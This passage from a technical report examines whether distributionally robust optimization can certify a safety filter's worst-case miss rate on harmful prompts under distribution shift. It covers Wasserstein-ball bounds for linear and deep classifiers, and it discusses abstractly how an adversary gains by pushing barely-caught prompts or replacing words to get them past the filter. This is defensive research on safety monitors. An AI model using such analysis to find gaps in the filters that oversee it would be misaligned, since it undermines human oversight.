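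The calculation is also quick. Shafieezadeh-Abadeh and colleagues wrote the highest and lowest error rates over the distributions in a Wasserstein ball as two linear programs, which are optimization problems that computers solve easily. Solving them took 0.05 seconds with 1,000 examples, while training the robust classifier took 9.2 seconds.

### Distance to the boundary

For a linear classifier, d(x) is the distance from x to the separating plane, which is the margin divided by ‖w‖, or zero if x is on the wrong side. No change to x shorter than d(x) can change a correct classification, so d(x) is also a pointwise certificate. The same 3,000 distances therefore give a certificate for each prompt and one for the whole distribution, without further information about the classifier.

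The two certificates limit the adversary differently. A pointwise limit of 0.05 lets every prompt move by up to 0.05, so if all the prompts are 0.5 from the boundary, none of them flips. An average limit of 0.05 also allows a tenth of the prompts to move by 0.5 while the others stay where they are, and then 10% of all prompts flip. *Distributionally and Adversarially Robust Logistic Regression via Intersecting Wasserstein Balls* (Selvi, Kreačić and colleagues, 2024) describes the pointwise limit as a Wasserstein ball of order infinity, in which the distance between distributions is the longest move, not the average move. Any shift within the pointwise limit is also within an average limit of the same size, so the worst-case error rate under the average limit is at least as high. The average limit more naturally describes traffic in which most users write as before and a few rewrite their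 prompts heavily.

Ho-Nguyen and Wright also work out when the worst-case error rate stays below a target ρ. It does so exactly when

ρ × (average distance to the boundary among the nearest share ρ of inputs) ≥ ε.

The average in parentheses is a conditional value-at-risk, a measure from finance of the average outcome in the worst few percent of cases. For a target of 10% at radius 0.05, the nearest 10% of prompts must be 0.5 away on average. A target of 2% is much harder to meet because the nearest 2% would have to be 2.5 away on average. The filter in the running example already misses 0.67% of prompts, which count as 0 away, so the other 1.33% would have to average 3.75. Prompts far from the boundary don't affect this average, so making the filter more confident about easy cases does not improve the certificate.

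Training for the lowest worst-case error rate is harder than training for the lowest worst-case loss. Ho-Nguyen and Wright prove that, for linear classifiers, minimizing the worst-case error rate amounts to minimizing ε‖w‖ plus the average "ramp" loss, which is 1 for margins below zero, falls linearly to 0 at a margin of 1, and is 0 for larger margins. Because this loss never exceeds 1, one badly mislabeled example cannot dominate the training as it can with the hinge loss. The ramp loss was also more robust in their experiments with mislabeled points.

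However, the ramp loss is not convex, so an algorithm might stop at a solution that is not the best one. Exact methods exist but do not scale well to large training sets. Standard descent methods nevertheless seemed to find the best solution in tests on three data distributions. Ho-Nguyen and Wright proved that these methods can stop only at the best solution, but their proof covers just a class of spherically symmetric distributions.

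If the radius is small enough, the solution is a maximum-margin classifier. Among the classifiers with the fewest errors on the sample, this is the one whose boundary is farthest from its nearest correctly classified point. With 3,000 equally weighted prompts and a margin of 0.5, the radius must be below 0.5/3,000, or about 0.00017, which is too small for the adversary to move even one correctly classified prompt across the boundary.

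### How large must the radius be?

All these worst cases are over a ball around the sample, and the sample is not the population it came from. Shafieezadeh-Abadeh and colleagues deal with this by making the ball large enough to contain the population. Suppose that the N examples are independent draws from a distribution P on n features, and that P has light tails, meaning that extreme inputs are sufficiently rare. (Any bounded set of inputs qualifies.) Once N is large enough, the required radius is

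ε_N = ( ln(c₁/η) / (c₂N) )^(1/n),

where η is the permitted chance of failure, and c₁ and c₂ are constants that depend on the tails, the number of features and the choice of distance. With probability at least 1 − η, the ball then contains P, and the true expected loss is no higher than the worst-case loss over the ball.

This guarantee, unlike the binomial bound, applies even to a classifier trained on the same examples. If the ball contains P, the worst-case loss is a valid bound for every linear classifier at once, including the one the developers picked because it looked best.

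Because of the exponent 1/n, halving the radius requires 2^n times as many examples. The table shows only N^(−1/n), the part of the formula that depends on the sample size.

| Number of features | 3,000 examples | 3 million examples |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.018 | 0.0006 |
| 10 | 0.45 | 0.23 |
| 100 | 0.92 | 0.86 |
| 1,000 | 0.99 | 0.99 |

With 100 features, a thousand times as much data shrinks the radius by less than 7%. This is because turning the sample into the population means spreading the probability at each sample point over the surrounding space, and in many dimensions most of that space is far from every sample point. For example, covering a unit cube at a spacing of 0.1 takes about 100 points in two dimensions and 10 billion in ten.

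Other work from the period has the same difficulty. *A Robust Learning Algorithm for Regression Models Using Distributionally Robust Optimization* (2017) also gives a Wasserstein ball radius that shrinks as one over the m-th root of N, where N is the number of samples and m is the dimension of the data. Bennouna and Van Parys (2022) object in *Holistic Robust Data-Driven Decisions* that the ball needed for such a guarantee can be too large.

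Later theorists avoided the problem by requiring less. To bound a classifier's loss, the worst-case loss over the ball only has to be at least the true loss for the classifiers under consideration, which can hold even if the ball does not contain the population. A linear classifier reduces each input to one number, so most differences between the sample and the population do not affect it. *Regularization via Mass Transportation* credits Blanchet and coauthors with a radius that shrinks as 1/√N, and proves its own bound, which does not worsen with dimension, for restricted sets of classifiers.

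A standard argument from learning theory gives a rough size for the radius. Suppose that every input has a length of at most 2 and that developers consider only weight vectors with a norm of at most 2 and no added constant. With 3,000 examples and 95% confidence, the true logistic loss exceeds the average loss on those examples by at most about 0.24, for all such classifiers at once and with any number of features. A radius of 0.12 would add the same amount to the average loss of a classifier with a norm of 2.

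The calculation is easier still for a filter that developers fixed before testing. Suppose they decide in advance to count every harmful test prompt that the filter either misses or catches from less than 0.5 inside the boundary. If they find 20 such prompts in 3,000, all of them misses, the binomial bound from the running example applies to this count as well. With 95% confidence, at most 0.97% of the population is missed or within 0.5 of the boundary. Setting t = 2 in the dual formula for the error rate then gives

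worst-case miss rate ≤ 0.05 × 2 + 0.97% ≈ 11%

for every distribution within 0.05 of the population. The number of features does not appear anywhere.

### Sampling error and shift

Of that 11%, 10 points come from allowing the traffic to change. Another 0.67 points are the misses seen in the test, and only about 0.3 points come from having a finite sample. Sampling error and shift can be separated in the same way for any Wasserstein ball, because the distance obeys the triangle inequality. If P is the population behind the sample and Q is the distribution in use, then

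W(Q, sample) ≤ W(Q, P) + W(P, sample).

A ball around the sample therefore contains Q if its radius is at least the sum of a sampling radius and a shift radius. More data reduces the sampling radius but not the shift radius, which does not depend on the sample.

In the example with restricted weights, a filter with a norm of 2 and an average training loss of 0.10 would have a true loss of at most 0.34 on new inputs from the same source. A shift of 0.05 would raise the bound to 0.44. With 300,000 examples instead of 3,000, these bounds would fall to about 0.12 and 0.22, still 0.10 apart.

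The "out-of-sample" theorem for logistic regression covers only the radius needed for sampling error. Shafieezadeh-Abadeh and colleagues assume that training and test examples come from the same distribution, and their radius shrinks to zero as the sample grows. With unlimited data, the robust classifier becomes the ordinary one and has no protection against shift. The same formula, L + ε‖w‖, can cover a shift only if ε also includes a radius for that shift, which the theorem does not include.

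Many later theorems have the same limitation. Birrell and Shen classify eight earlier works on Wasserstein balls by how they treat the radius. Four consider only a radius that shrinks to zero as data accumulate, which suits guarding against overfitting. One considers only a fixed radius, which suits guarding against an adversary, and three cover both. Bennouna and Van Parys also separate statistical error, which shrinks as 1/√N, from noise and corrupted data, which remain no matter how much data one collects. They consider statistical error perhaps the mildest of these problems.

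Developers often choose the radius by cross-validation. They train with several radii and keep the one that does best on held-out data. This finds a good radius for sampling error, but the held-out data come from the same source as the training data, so they contain no information about how far future traffic will shift.

Selvi and colleagues explicitly use a shift radius. They consider a developer who has a few examples from the true distribution and many from a related one, such as synthetic data or data from another region. They draw a ball around each sample and guard only against distributions that lie in both balls, which makes the result less conservative. Minimizing the logistic loss over the overlap is NP-hard, so they solve an approximate version. A filter developer could use real attacks as the small sample and synthetic harmful prompts as the large one. But the second ball is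 valid only if the developer knows or can estimate the distance between the synthetic and real distributions.

That distance is also hard to estimate from samples in high dimensions. Two samples of 3,000 prompts from the same source would look far apart in a space with hundreds of features, because few points in one sample have a close neighbor in the other. For a fixed linear filter, the operator can compare only the scores, which are single numbers, and a few thousand of them give a good estimate. But the operator would need a representative sample of harmful prompts from actual use, and could then count how many the filter missed without estimating the distance.

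## Can the worst-case loss of a deep network be bounded?

Any deep network with a known Lipschitz constant has a bound on its worst-case loss, but with many layers this bound is usually too large to be useful. Researchers have found tighter bounds for smooth networks, small shifts and small models. The formula that is exact for a linear classifier gives only an upper bound for a deep network, and the true worst case may be far below it.

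### What fails without linearity

Duality still holds. Sinha, Namkoong and Duchi (2017), in *Certifying Some Distributional Robustness with Principled Adversarial Training*, state it for any continuous loss and any continuous measure of the cost of moving an input. The worst case over a Wasserstein ball therefore still reduces to choosing one penalty λ and finding, for each example x, the input x′ that maximizes

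loss(x′) − λ‖x′ − x‖.

The difficulty is finding x′. A deep network's loss can have many peaks of different heights around x, and there is no formula for the highest one.

The search for the worst input can be hard in a network with ReLU units. A ReLU unit outputs its input if that input is positive and zero otherwise, so each unit is either on or off. The network is linear for any fixed pattern of on and off units, so the search would be easy if we knew the pattern at the worst input. But a network with 300 units has up to 2³⁰⁰ patterns, or about 10⁹⁰.

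Building on work by Katz and coauthors, Sinha and colleagues prove that finding the worst change within a box around an input is NP-hard for ReLU networks. They encode logic puzzles as networks, so a fast method that worked for every ReLU network would also solve those puzzles quickly, which nobody knows how to do. The problem could still be easy for some particular networks.

Attack algorithms avoid the difficulty by following the slope of the loss uphill from x. They often find a damaging change, but they may stop at one of the lower peaks. The loss an attack reaches is therefore only a lower bound on the worst-case loss, while a certificate requires an upper bound. Even if every attack tried on a filter has failed, a better search might still find an input that gets through.

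### Multiplying the layers

A bound based on the loss's Lipschitz constant K needs no search, since a radius of ε adds at most Kε to the average loss. Because K is hard to compute exactly, people usually bound it layer by layer. Each layer multiplies its input by a matrix W and then applies a nonlinear step. The norm ‖W‖ is the most that the matrix can stretch a vector, and common nonlinear steps such as ReLU and tanh never increase distances. For a network with d layers, this gives

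K ≤ ‖W₁‖ × ‖W₂‖ × … × ‖W_d‖.

With twelve layers of norm 2, the product of the norms is 2¹² = 4,096, so a radius of 0.001 adds up to 4.1 to the loss. A missed prompt has a logistic loss of at least 0.69, so this bound doesn't rule out the filter missing every prompt. If the filter's average loss is 0.10, the radius has to be below about 0.00014 for the bound on the miss rate to fall under 100%. For a linear classifier with a norm of 2 and the same average loss, the radius only has to be below 0.30.

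The product of the layers' norms can be far above the network's true constant because the layers may stretch in different directions. Suppose the first layer doubles one feature and halves another, and the second layer does the reverse. Both have a norm of 2, so the product is 4, but together they never increase distances. Six such pairs give a product of 4,096 for a network whose true constant is 1.

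Even the true constant may be pessimistic, because the network may be that steep only far from any prompt that people write.

Normalization layers, which most language models use to keep their internal values on a standard scale, make the product especially large. They divide a vector by its typical size plus a small constant c that prevents division by zero. According to Chu, this step has a Lipschitz constant of 1/√c, which is about 316 for the common choice c = 0.00001. Chaining 24 of these layers multiplies the bound by about 10⁶⁰.

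Developers could instead force every layer to have a norm of at most 1 and leave out the normalization. The network's Lipschitz constant would then be at most 1, and a radius of 0.05 would add no more than 0.05 to the loss. But the scores of two prompts at a distance of 0.5 could differ by at most 0.5, so the filter could not confidently classify both a harmful prompt and a harmless one close to it.

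### Smooth networks and a squared penalty

Sinha and colleagues make the search easier by penalizing the square of the distance. For each example they define a surrogate loss,

φ(x) = sup over x′ of { loss(x′) − γ‖x′ − x‖² },

where γ is a penalty that they choose in advance. By this definition, the loss at any x′ is at most φ(x) + γ‖x′ − x‖². Averaging over all the moves that turn the sample into a distribution Q gives the certificate

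loss under Q ≤ γε² + average of φ(x),

where ε now limits the root-mean-square move. This is a stricter limit than one on the average move, because it makes long moves very expensive. With 3,000 prompts and a radius of 0.05, an adversary who moves a single prompt can send it 2.7 units away, compared with 150 units under an average limit.

The certificate is valid for any γ, but using it requires computing φ, which is easier when the loss is smooth. A loss is smooth if its slope changes at a limited rate, so that its curvature is at most some number S. Subtracting the penalty adds downward curvature in every direction. If γ is greater than S, this outweighs any upward curvature in the loss, so the loss minus the penalty is a concave function with a single peak. An algorithm that moves uphill from x will then reach the true maximum.

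ReLU networks do not meet this requirement, because the slope of a ReLU unit jumps from 0 to 1 at a single point, and no penalty is large enough to cancel that jump. Sinha and colleagues instead use exponential linear units, whose slope changes gradually. Many current transformers also use smooth units, so the requirement excludes fewer of today's filters than it may seem to.

Smoothness also gives a simple formula. At a distance r from x, a smooth loss is at most its value at x, plus the slope at x times r, plus ½Sr². Averaging over the sample gives

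worst-case loss ≤ L + gε + ½Sε²,

where L is the average loss and g is the root-mean-square slope at the examples. If g is 2 and S is 100, a radius of 0.01 adds at most 0.025 to the loss and a radius of 0.1 adds at most 0.7. At a radius of 1, the bound is 52 higher than the average loss.

This is a great improvement at small radii if S is 100, but it is also hard to prove a limit on the curvature of a deep network. A layer-by-layer calculation gives a limit that grows roughly with the square of the Lipschitz product. For the twelve-layer network, that limit would be around 4,096², or 17 million. At a radius of 0.001, the curvature term alone would then add about 8, which is worse than the Lipschitz bound.

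In practice, Sinha and colleagues computed φ with 15 uphill steps per example and checked the curvature only at the training examples, a check they describe as approximate. Their main test used a small network with three convolutional layers on MNIST, a standard set of handwritten digits. With the penalty they chose, the inner problem was strongly concave for 98% of the training images. When they halved the penalty to cover larger shifts, it was non-concave for more than 10% of them.

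For images that fail the check, the uphill search may stop too early and the computed φ may be too small, so the result is an estimate, not a proven bound. Passing the check does not prove the bound either, because the loss may curve differently a short distance from the image.

On test images, the certificate was close to the estimated worst-case loss near the radius that training had achieved. For a fixed γ, the certificate increases linearly with ε² and equals the true worst-case loss only at that radius. The researchers could not measure the worst-case loss directly, so they estimated it with the same kind of uphill search, and any input the search missed would be missing from both curves. They also left out the allowance for sampling error, which can be very large for deep networks.

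The network lost little accuracy when trained against these perturbed examples. It still classified at least 99% of the unaltered test images correctly, although training took 5 to 10 times as long as ordinary training. The method matched or outperformed other adversarial training methods against changes too small for people to notice, but did worse against large changes, particularly when the attacker could alter every pixel by the same amount.

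In another experiment, Sinha and colleagues trained an ordinary program and a robust one to balance a pole on a moving cart, then changed the physics in ways that no attacker had optimized. When gravity was five times as strong, the ordinary program kept the pole up for an average of 190 steps and the robust one for 398, out of a maximum of 400. The benefit of robust training thus extended beyond the perturbations used in training. However, the programs stored their decisions in tables, so the experiment is not evidence about deep networks.

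Sinha and colleagues claim guarantees only for small to moderate robustness. A tight bound over a larger radius requires a smaller γ, but if γ is too small, the search can again have many peaks. Keeping γ large would still give a valid certificate, but the term γε² would soon dominate it as the radius grew. With γ at 100 and a radius of 0.5, that term adds 25 to the bound on the loss, before φ is counted.

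### First-order estimates

At a very small radius, only the slopes at the examples matter. Bai, Jiang and colleagues (2023), in *Wasserstein distributional robustness of neural networks*, use this to approximate the worst-case loss as

L + εΥ, with Υ = (average of ‖slope‖^q)^(1/q).

The exponent q depends on how the radius limits the adversary. If every input can move by at most ε, q is 1 and Υ is the average slope. If the limit applies to the root-mean-square move, q is 2 and Υ is the g of the previous formula. If half the examples have a slope of 1 and half have a slope of 3, Υ is 2 under the first limit and about 2.24 under the second. The second value is larger because the adversary can move the steeper examples farther than the others.

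This approximation is quick to compute because it needs only one slope per example and no search. But its error becomes negligible only as the radius shrinks to zero, and has no general bound at any particular radius. A network's loss could be completely flat at every test prompt and rise sharply 0.01 away, and the estimated increase would still be zero at every radius.

The table compares the increases in loss calculated by three methods for an invented network with a root-mean-square slope of 2, a curvature of at most 100 and a Lipschitz constant of 50.

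| Radius | First-order estimate | Curvature bound | Lipschitz bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 0.002 | 0.002 | 0.05 |
| 0.01 | 0.02 | 0.025 | 0.5 |
| 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.7 | 5 |
| 1 | 2 | 52 | 50 |

The curvature bound shows that the first-order estimate is nearly exact at a radius of 0.001, but that the true increase in loss could be more than three times the estimate at a radius of 0.1. An operator who had only the estimate could not tell these cases apart.

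Bai and colleagues also convert the loss into accuracy. They reason that when an input becomes misclassified, its loss rises from the typical loss of a correct answer to that of a wrong one, so a limited rise in the average loss allows only a limited number of new errors. Suppose a filter's caught prompts have an average loss of 0.1 and its missed prompts 2.0. If a shift raises the average loss by 0.02, at most 0.02/1.9, or about 1.1%, of the prompts become misses. A miss rate of 0.67% would then rise to at most about 1.7%.

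But an attacker would choose prompts that the filter only just catches. These already have a loss of almost 0.69, and pushing them just across the boundary raises it very little. Bai and colleagues exclude this case by assuming that the classes are well separated, so that small attacks rarely succeed, which is close to what the operator of a safety filter wants to prove.

They tested the method on CIFAR-10, a collection of small color photographs in ten categories, using up to 60 networks that other researchers had trained to resist attacks. Calculating the bounds for 100 images took 0.2 to 1.5 seconds, depending on the architecture, while a standard set of attacks took 3 to 39 minutes. The bounds were reliable for small changes. But when the attacker could change each color value by 8/255, the lower bound on accuracy for some networks was higher than their accuracy under an actual attack.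 Those bounds were false, because worst-case accuracy can't be higher than accuracy under an actual attack.

The same experiments show that an adversary is harder to resist when its changes are limited only on average. At the same radius of 8/255, the best networks averaged 58% accuracy when the limit applied to each image, but only 45% when it applied to the root-mean-square change across images. The attacker gained by leaving already misclassified images alone and changing others more. A version of the attack that did not do this left accuracy at 79%, greatly overstating the networks' robustness.

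### Concave certificates

A Lipschitz bound assumes the loss keeps rising at its steepest rate, however far an input moves. Chu replaces this linear growth with a curve that can level off. For each example x, the growth rate Δ(x, t) is the most the loss can rise when x moves by at most t. The curve, Δmax(t), is the largest of these values over all examples.

Suppose that no move shorter than 1 raises the loss, and that a move of 1 or more raises it by 2. With an average budget of 0.1, the adversary can move a tenth of the inputs by 1 and raise the average loss by 0.2, although Δmax(0.1) is zero. To allow for this, Chu uses the least concave majorant, which is the lowest curve that lies on or above Δmax and never bends upward. In the example, it is a straight line from 0 at distance 0 to 2 at distance 1, followed by a flat line. Its height at 0.1 is 0.2, which is the exact answer. In general,

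worst-case loss ≤ L + (least concave majorant of Δmax at ε).

This holds even if the loss has jumps, so it also applies to the miss rate directly. Its weakness is that it computes Δmax from the most vulnerable example and treats all the others as equally vulnerable. The earlier filter, for example, misses 0.67% of prompts and has 1% of prompts at 0.1 from the boundary, 4% at 0.3 and the rest at 1.0. Its exact worst-case miss rate at a radius of 0.05 was about 9.4%. The concave certificate allows for every prompt being only 0.1 away, in which case half of them could flip, so its bound is about 51%. Chu's matching lower bound, which averages over the examples, is about 6.6%.

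Finding the growth rate of a deep network requires the same hard search as before. For practical use, Chu therefore defines an "adversarial score" as any concave, non-decreasing curve F that lies above the growth rate at every input. Composing the scores of the layers gives a score for the whole network. If one layer turns a change of t into at most F₁(t), and the next turns a change of t into at most F₂(t), then together they turn a change of t into at most F₂(F₁(t)).

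The gain over the Lipschitz bound comes from layers whose output levels off. A tanh unit's output always lies between −1 and 1, so it can't change by more than 2. For an input change of t, its score is 2·tanh(t/2), which is 0.92 when t is 1 and just under 2 when t is 10, whereas the Lipschitz bounds are 1 and 10. Chu also gives curves that level off for normalization and for attention with bounded inputs, two central parts of a transformer. For ReLU units, purely linear layers and the cross-entropy loss, the score equals the Lipschitz bound, so there is no gain.

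In a version of the twelve-layer network, each layer has a norm of 2 and ends in tanh units, and distance is measured as the largest change in any one feature. For this network, the adversarial score is much better than the Lipschitz bound only at radii where both are close to useless. At a radius of 0.001, combining the twelve scores limits the change in the output to 1.79, compared with 4.10 from the Lipschitz product, but the output lies between −1 and 1 and so can never change by more than 2. At a radius of 0.0001, the two limits are 0.40 and 0.41.

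Chu compared the certificates directly on a simple regression task, training a tanh network with two layers of 16 units to predict the travel time to Madrid's city center from 1,000 points in the city, using only their coordinates. The adversarial score was tighter than the Lipschitz bound at every radius up to 0.001, while the first-order estimate could be too high or too low. Chu also trained larger networks on MNIST and found that the gap between training and test accuracy did not grow sharply with width or depth. This is consistent with the theory but does not show how tight the certificate would be for a deep classifier.

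### Small and shallow networks

If a network is small enough, a computer can search all its on-off patterns. A digit classifier with one hidden layer of 20 ReLU units has at most about a million patterns, and finding the nearest misclassified input within each one is an easy convex problem. The computer can thus find the exact distance d(x) from each test image to the nearest input that the network gets wrong. The dual formula for the worst-case error rate uses only these distances, so it applies as it did to a linear classifier.

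Ho-Nguyen and Wright's tail-risk condition carries over in the same way. If the 2% of images nearest to an error are on average 0.5 away from one, the worst-case error rate stays at or below 2% for radii up to 0.02 × 0.5 = 0.01. This result is exact because, unlike the concave certificate, it uses each image's own distance.

Each extra unit can double the number of patterns to search, so 40 units could have a trillion patterns. Solvers rule out many patterns without examining them, but in 2017 Sinha and colleagues considered exact verification computationally impractical even for small networks. For a larger network, one can replace the exact distance with a lower bound, the margin divided by the Lipschitz constant. With a constant of 4,096, the same test would require the lowest 2% of margins to average 2,048.

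More of the theory of linear models applies to shallow convex networks. Suppose a network has one hidden layer and developers fix in advance which inputs switch each unit on. The score is then a weighted sum of the original features, with a separate set of weights for each unit that is on. Training such a network with the logistic loss is a convex problem, so standard software can find the best weights without getting stuck in a poor local solution, as can happen with an ordinary deep network.

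If we treat the switched copies of the features as the input, the classifier is linear and the exact formula for the worst-case loss applies. But the ball then contains all small changes to the switched features, including combinations that no input could produce. It may also exclude a small change to the original input that turns a unit on or off, because the switched features can jump when that happens. The formula therefore doesn't give a guarantee of the same size for the original inputs.

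The worst-case loss is also exactly L + Kε for some deeper networks, provided that the loss on harmful inputs is convex in the input and inputs can lie anywhere in space. A convex loss keeps rising at least as fast in any direction in which it has started to rise, so an adversary can exploit the steepest slope from any starting point, as with a linear classifier. However, the inputs that such a filter catches must form a convex region, so it cannot catch two harmful prompts and still allow a harmless one on the line between them. K may also remain difficult to compute.

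### Points in space and words in a prompt

Most of these methods require inputs that can change by arbitrarily small amounts. Sinha and colleagues work with vectors of real numbers, and Bai and colleagues with images whose color values lie between 0 and 1. A prompt is a sequence of tokens from a fixed vocabulary, so it cannot change by arbitrarily small amounts.

A language model converts each token into a vector, called an embedding, and then computes with continuous values. One could therefore calculate a certificate for changes to the embeddings. It would be valid for real prompts, but it would also cover vectors that do not correspond to any token, which makes the bound higher than necessary.

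The gaps between token embeddings also allow a much simpler argument. Suppose no two tokens have embeddings closer than 0.5. Replacing even one token then moves a prompt by at least 0.5, so a shift that moves prompts by 0.001 on average can change at most 0.001/0.5 = 0.2% of them. The miss rate can therefore rise by at most 0.2 percentage points, however the network classifies the changed prompts. For the same shift, the Lipschitz bound for the twelve-layer network was vacuous.

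This count of changed prompts gives a bound that is hard for a deep-network certificate to beat. In the example, the bound on the miss rate rises by 2 percentage points for every 0.01 of radius. A bound obtained by converting a logistic-loss certificate into a miss rate rises more slowly only if the network's Lipschitz constant is below about 1.4.

Embeddings also do not provide an obvious distance between prompts of different lengths. If a user inserts a word at the beginning, every later token shifts by one position. A position-by-position comparison would then find differences almost everywhere, even though the prompt's meaning may be the same.

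Chu's main theorem does not require a continuous space, so it avoids embeddings. Distance can be the number of words replaced, and the growth rate is then the most harm that a given number of replacements can do. If no single replacement gets any of the caught prompts past the filter, every new miss takes at least two replacements. A shift that replaces an average of 0.02 words per prompt therefore adds at most 1 percentage point to the miss rate on the test prompts. A bound based only on the number of changed prompts would be 2 points.

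Checking this condition means trying every replacement. With a vocabulary of 50,000 words, a twelve-word prompt has about 600,000 variants with one word replaced, so 3,000 such prompts have about 1.8 billion. Each prompt has about 165 billion variants with two words replaced.

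## Does distributionally robust training give a deep classifier a guarantee on new data?

Several theorems show that distributionally robust training gives a deep classifier a guarantee on new data, but for a network with a billion weights they require more training examples than anyone could collect. Testing the finished network on a few thousand fresh prompts gives a far tighter bound, however it was trained. In experiments, robust training has raised accuracy on groups of inputs that ordinarily trained networks classify poorly, though no theorem predicted by how much.

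The deep-network bounds in the previous section apply to a fixed network, but training picks weights that do well on the training examples. A robustly trained network has a low worst-case loss over distributions near its training sample, but its loss on the population that sample was drawn from could be much higher. Generalization theorems limit this difference.

### Bounds for every model at once

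Le and Malick (2024), in *Universal generalization guarantees for Wasserstein distributionally robust models*, prove a very general theorem of this kind. Suppose that developers train on n independent examples and choose a radius ρ greater than α/√n, where α is a constant that depends on the class of models. If n is large enough, then with probability at least 1 − δ,

true expected loss ≤ worst-case loss over the ball around the sample

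for every model in the class at once. The older radius for logistic regression barely shrank when there were many features. This one shrinks as 1/√n however many features there are.

For the guarantee to hold, the inputs must form a closed and bounded set, the loss must be continuous, and the class of classifiers must not be too rich. ReLU networks with bounded weights can meet these conditions. The inputs can be prompts of a fixed length, with distance measured as the number of words that differ.

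The proof starts from the dual formula, which averages a quantity over the n examples for each model and each penalty λ. Such an average is usually within about 1/√n of its true value, and Le and Malick show that this holds for all models and all relevant penalties at once. So the sample's worst-case loss at radius ρ is at least the population's worst-case loss at radius ρ − α/√n. The part of ρ above α/√n therefore protects against shift, up to a limit that depends on the class of models.

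But α can be enormous. Its formula is

α = 48(M + 1/λ₀)(I + 2/λ₀) + (2M/λ₀)√(2 ln(2/δ)).

M is the largest possible loss. I, the entropy integral, measures how many noticeably different models the class contains, and it grows as the square root of the number of weights. λ₀ is a positive lower bound on the best penalty for every model in the class. For deep networks, the theorem proves that λ₀ exists but does not give its value.

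The table below shows how many examples a radius of 0.05 requires at 95% confidence, with M and λ₀ set to 1 and I set to the square root of the number of weights.

| Model | Weights | α | Examples needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small linear classifier | 10 | 500 | 100 million |
| Linear probe | 4,096 | 6,300 | 16 billion |
| Deep network | 1 billion | 3 million | 3.7 million billion |

The training sets described earlier held between 3,175 and 105,000 prompts, too few even for ten weights.

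Setting λ₀ to 1 is also generous. For logistic regression with squared distances, Le and Malick prove that λ₀ is at least ω / (8(1 + e^(DΩ))), where D is the diameter of a ball containing the inputs, and ω and Ω are the smallest and largest squared lengths of the weight vector. If inputs have a length of at most 2 and weight vectors have lengths between 1 and 2, this lower bound is about 1.4 × 10⁻⁸.

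The theorem also excludes many model classes that developers would naturally consider. It requires a positive "critical radius", which is the smallest average distance, over all models in the class, that the data would have to move to reach a model's highest loss. A network whose last-layer weights are all zero gives every input the same score, so its loss is the same on every harmful prompt. The data are then already at the highest loss, so one such network in the class makes the critical radius zero and violates the assumption. For logistic regression, requiring the weight vector to have some minimum length excludes such models, but a deep network can ignore its input in many more ways, for instance if every ReLU unit in one layer is off.

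Le and Malick acknowledge that the constants could be sharper. They suggest using the structure of particular models or considering only the small set of models that training is likely to reach.

Another approach limits how steep the network can be. Liu, Jiao and colleagues (2025), in *Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Nonparametric Regression*, study robust training of ReLU networks with a Lipschitz constant of at most K. For any distribution within ρ of the population, they bound the trained network's excess loss, meaning its loss beyond that of the best smooth function for that distribution. Ignoring constants and logarithms, the bound is

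√(number of weights / n) + K^(−s/(d+1)) + ρK,

where d is the number of features and s measures how smooth the target function is. A small K limits the damage from a shift, but it also prevents the network from following a target that changes quickly.

If the shift is negligible and K is chosen well, this bound shrinks as n^(−s/(2d+3s)). With 100 features and s = 1, halving the bound takes 2²⁰³ times as many examples. If the shift has a fixed size, the bound stays above zero however large n is, because a smaller K reduces the last term but increases the middle one.

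### Robustness to reweighting

Robust training can also use an ambiguity set whose distributions differ only in how often each kind of input occurs. Zhou and Liu study sets of this kind, defined by a family of divergences indexed by a number k, in *Rademacher Complexity for Distributionally Robust Learning* (2026). Like sets based on the Kullback–Leibler divergence, these sets cannot cover a new language or a new style of attack.

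For k = 2, the worst-case loss at radius ρ is at most the average loss plus √(2ρ) times the loss's standard deviation. The filter described earlier missed 0.67% of prompts overall and 4% of those about weapons. When weapons prompts grew from a tenth to half of the harmful traffic, its miss rate rose to about 2.1%. That shift has a divergence of 0.89, and the standard deviation of the misses is 0.081, so the bound at this radius is 0.67% + 1.33 × 8.1%, or about 11.5%. The bound is much higher than 2.1% because it also covers shifts that increase only the prompts the filter misses.

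The worst-case miss rate over such a set depends only on the ordinary miss rate, and never falls when the ordinary rate rises. So the classifier with the lowest ordinary miss rate also has the lowest worst-case miss rate. Robust training can produce a different classifier only because it minimizes a smoother loss instead of the miss rate itself.

Zhou and Liu prove that the trained model's worst-case loss approaches the lowest achievable in its model class as the sample grows. At k = 2, their bound on the difference shrinks as n^(−1/4), so halving it takes 16 times as much data. As k increases, which makes the ambiguity set smaller, the rate approaches the usual n^(−1/2).

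The bound also contains a root of a factor that depends on the type of model. The table shows how this factor grows, ignoring constants, and its approximate value for 100 features and a hidden layer of 1,000 units.

| Model | Growth with d features and m hidden units | Value |
|---|---|---|
| Linear classifier | √d | 10 |
| One hidden layer of ReLU units | m^1.5 × √d | 316,000 |
| Gaussian-kernel model | 2√d × Γ((d+3)/2) × (32 + 2,560d)^((d+1)/2) | 10³⁴⁰ |

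A Gaussian-kernel model scores an input by its closeness to other points, and the table's value for this model assumes that the inputs extend about as far as the kernel's width. Γ is the gamma function, which extends factorials to non-whole numbers. None of these results covers a network with several hidden layers. The experiments used only linear classifiers on synthetic data. In them, as the theory predicts, robust generalization was harder with more features, and a penalty on large weights helped.

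### Bounds for a shifted target

Most theorems about DRO bound either the loss without shift or the worst-case loss over the whole ball. Li and colleagues object that such bounds only get worse as the radius grows, so the bounds give no reason to choose a larger one. Li and colleagues instead bound the excess loss on the distribution where the model is used.

Let Δ be the Wasserstein distance between the training population and that target distribution, and let L be the Lipschitz constant of the steepest model in the class. For ordinary training, the part of the bound due to shift is LΔ. For robust training with radius r, it becomes

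L × max(0, Δ − r) + penalty.

The penalty is how much a shift of size r could raise the loss of the best model for the training population. Both bounds also include a sampling error and the difference between the lowest losses achievable on the two distributions.

Suppose the class contains linear filters with norms up to 2, and the shift is 0.05. The bound for ordinary training then has a shift term of 0.10. With robust training at a radius of 0.05, the term falls to 0.025 if the best filter for the training population has a norm of 0.5, but stays at 0.10 if that filter has a norm of 2. Robust training therefore improves the bound most when the class contains models much steeper than the task requires.

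Deep networks seem to fit that description, since L could be 4,096 for the twelve-layer network in the previous section. The shift term for ordinary training would then be 205. Robust training replaces this term with the penalty, but computing the penalty requires finding a deep network's worst-case loss, which is the original difficulty. The sampling error for ordinary training is also too large to be useful. With a billion weights, 3,000 examples and the same entropy integral as before, it is about 14,000, while the loss lies between 0 and 1.

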